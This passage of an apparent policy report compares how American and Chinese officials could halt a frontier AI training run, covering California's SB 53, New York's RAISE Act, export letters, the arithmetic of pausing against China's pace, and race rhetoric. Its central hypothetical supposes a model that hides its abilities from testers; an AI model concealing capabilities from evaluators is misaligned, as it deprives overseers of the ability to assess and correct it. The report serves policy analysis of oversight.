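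SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises legally binding. If a company's published framework commits it to pause under certain conditions and it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue. The company can change the framework but must publish its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Jernite and colleagues put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

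New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, but the reports are due sooner, within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, but it does not regulate how labs train their models.

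| American measure | Does it bind companies? | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter to Anthropic | Yes, for 18 days | Release to foreigners |
| Executive order of 2 June | No | Nothing directly |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, if companies keep their word |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Some training and testing |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Secrecy about risks and incidents |
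| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Secrecy about risks and incidents |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Yes | Discrimination by employers |

### Halting a training run this week

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou and a lab in San Francisco are each training a model that has begun to hide its abilities from testers. Officials in both countries find out on a Monday and want the runs stopped by Friday.

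In China, a vice-premier or the head of the CAC could decide this alone. The rules on generative AI give them no authority over an unreleased model, but the CAC could summon the founder at short notice and tell him to stop. If officials needed a legal basis, they could probably find one in the broad laws on national security or data.

The founder could try to change their minds. He might ask the provincial government to vouch for him, or ask a state fund that owns part of the lab to point out what the delay would cost. Chinese law also allows companies to sue government agencies. But he will need the CAC's approval for his next chatbot, and he may need permission to travel. If he resists, he will most likely obey only in part, shutting down the main run but continuing smaller experiments that the officials don't know to ask about. The officials would need someone who can read the lab's computing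 records to catch that.

Outsiders might never hear of an order to halt a training run, because the lab would have no customers to inform and officials would have no duty to announce it. The public learned of the CAC's visits to DeepSeek and Moonshot in September because someone told The Information, and news of a halted run might leak in the same way.

In the United States, officials would first have to find a legal route, and none fits well. Commerce could send another "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein thinks the weights themselves are the "cleanest fit" for export law, so this letter would have a stronger legal basis than the one about Fable. But it would only bar the lab's foreign employees from the model, and citizens and permanent residents could continue the run. Losing the foreign employees might still cripple it, since American labs depend heavily on foreign researchers. Rozenshtein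 adds that such a control might exclude some of the people who know how to fix the problem.

The president also has emergency powers over transactions in which foreigners have an interest. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, those powers are an even weaker legal basis, partly because Congress barred their use to restrict "informational materials". Officials could threaten the lab's government contracts, as the Pentagon had already done with Anthropic. Congress could also pass a law, but it could not do so by Friday.

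The simplest way for the US government to restrain an American lab would be to call its chief executive and ask. The labs paused parts of their own training in August and September, so a request backed by evidence of a model deceiving its testers might well succeed. If the chief executive refused and the government issued an order, the lab could ask a federal judge to suspend it within days, and would have a strong case. The lab could also publish the order and call its allies in Congress.

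The American public would probably find out about a halt, because a lab that objects can say so publicly and its employees talk to reporters. But if the lab agreed quietly, the halt could stay as secret as a Chinese one. The Commerce Department's letters are private unless someone releases them, and Just Security noted after the Fable order that the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons.

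So the Chinese run is more likely to stop by Friday if the leaders want it stopped. This assumes that officials found out on Monday, which is the least realistic part of the example. Federal testers at CAISI have agreements with the main American labs to examine models before release, with a focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They know what to look for but depend on the lab's cooperation. The CAC can inspect a lab without its consent, but there is no evidence that its inspectors test for deception. In both countries the warning would most likely come from the lab's own staff.

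### What could weaken a Chinese halt

Stopping one lab for a week is much easier than slowing the whole industry for a year. If Beijing halted DeepSeek alone, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai would keep training, and some of DeepSeek's researchers might join them. A halt meant to prevent loss of control over AI would have to cover every lab near the frontier.

The United States has fewer frontier labs to watch than China. Its computing power is also more concentrated, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google provided 84 percent of the American cloud market in late 2024, according to Jernite and colleagues. In China, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu all have significant shares of the AI cloud market. But the Chinese state directs some large computing centres itself and could tell their managers to cut a customer off.

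American AI is concentrated in a few large companies, which makes restraint easier to enforce but gives politicians a reason to avoid it. The ten largest companies on the American stock market are all technology firms with big stakes in AI, and they make up about 34 percent of the market's total value. Jernite and colleagues estimate that a wider group of AI-related companies, including unlisted labs, is worth about 38 percent of the American market and 23 percent of the Chinese one. A president who ordered a long halt would put many voters' pensions at risk.

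Local governments could also weaken a long Chinese halt. Zhejiang's officials were protective enough of DeepSeek to screen its investors, and Shenzhen's government publicly celebrated Huawei's work on DeepSeek's V4 model. Neither could legally defy Beijing, but the CAC relies on its provincial offices for much of its daily work, and a city that has subsidised a lab has reason to accept the lab's assurance that it has stopped. This would hardly matter in the first week, while the leadership was watching, but it would matter more after six months.

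Open weights are a bigger problem because no order can recall them. If Beijing halted DeepSeek, other groups could keep improving V4, as the Huawei-led team says it did in June with about 1,000 chips. Officials would then have to watch many modest projects as well as a few huge ones.

Training runs in rented data centres abroad, like those Alibaba and ByteDance have used in South-East Asia, would be the hardest to check. Washington may be no better placed than Beijing to stop one, even though the data centres use American chips, because export law doesn't clearly cover foreigners who use American technology remotely. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to such use. A Chinese lab training a model in Malaysia could therefore be largely hidden from both governments.

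### The argument from China's pace

Much of the American reluctance to slow down rests on the belief that Chinese labs would not slow down too. Amodei, for example, argues that American labs can slow down by no more than their lead over China.

The size of this allowance depends on how much the American labs slow down. Suppose the lead is *L* months, Chinese labs keep working at their present pace, and American labs continue at a fraction *s* of that pace. The lead then disappears after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. Here are the results for a lead of six to nine months:

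| American labs work at | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|
| Zero (a complete stop) | 6 to 9 months |
| Half speed | 12 to 18 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 to 36 months |

OpenAI's two-week pause in August lasted less than a tenth as long as the shortest of these periods, and it covered only part of the company's training. Someone who fully accepts Amodei's argument can therefore support much longer pauses than any lab announced in August. But nobody would want the lead to fall to zero, so the longest acceptable pause is shorter than the table shows.

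The formula assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace during a pause, but they couldn't if they depended on distilling American models. The American companies that complain the most about distillation therefore have the least reason to fear that a pause would let China take the lead.

Even with a comfortable lead, American labs would face obstacles to slowing down that are unrelated to China's pace. They would need to agree on what slowing down means. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, ask whether a limit should apply to a model's abilities, to computing power or to how a company divides its resources. The labs would also need a way to check one another, perhaps through independent evaluators who work inside each company. And they would need the government's consent, because some people argue that the president could use antitrust law against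 companies that agree to slow down together. Leicht and Singer noted in September that Trump wasn't interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

### Is any lead large enough?

Qian thinks the argument can't settle anything. Nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. People there told her that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with pacing. She infers from American policy that the real answer is "the larger, the better", which would put off a slowdown forever.

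She also describes how people avoid the evidence that the United States is ahead. When benchmarks show Chinese models trailing by months, these people point to something else China is good at. She examines several of these supposed advantages.

| Claimed Chinese advantage | Qian's answer |
|---|---|
| Talented researchers are returning home | Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 |
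| China generates about twice as much electricity | Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips |
| China has more data | Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and labs in both countries train on much the same internet |

She adds that raw data matters less than it used to, citing a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training will use 7 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, down from 67 percent in early 2024. A Chinese lab with a huge store of ordinary text would gain little from it during an American slowdown.

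Qian's case is stronger for a slowdown of several months than for one lasting years, because a chip shortage can't disappear within months. If Huawei learned to make many more good chips, China's electricity would become a real advantage. Qian partly concedes this when she says that cheap power helps to run less efficient chips. The people she met in Washington had no number in mind, but that doesn't mean nobody could choose a sensible one. A government could announce, for example, that it would support pacing whenever independent tests put the lead above six months. Supporters of the argument who refused to name a figure would then have to explain why.

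### How the race argument blocks laws

American companies also cite competition with China to oppose rules that would barely slow them down. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill, which the governor later vetoed, would "let China take the lead on AI".

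By 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It backs pro-industry candidates and opposes policies it thinks would help China. Transformer isn't a neutral observer, because its main funder also pays for work on catastrophic risks from AI, but the website and the fund are matters of public record.

The argument doesn't always stop regulation. California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, but lawmakers had dropped the earlier bill's required safety tests and asked mainly for published plans and reports. We can't tell how much of that change came from fear of China, since companies also objected to the cost and the risk of lawsuits.

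Some of the warnings exaggerated what China was doing. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge state project to build AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article adds that Beijing has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which such a project would need.

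American talk of a race also makes restraint harder for Chinese officials to defend. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai that year, a Chinese participant complained that this opening made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's rejection of pacing probably reflects this rivalry and may not last. Singer expects it could change if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.
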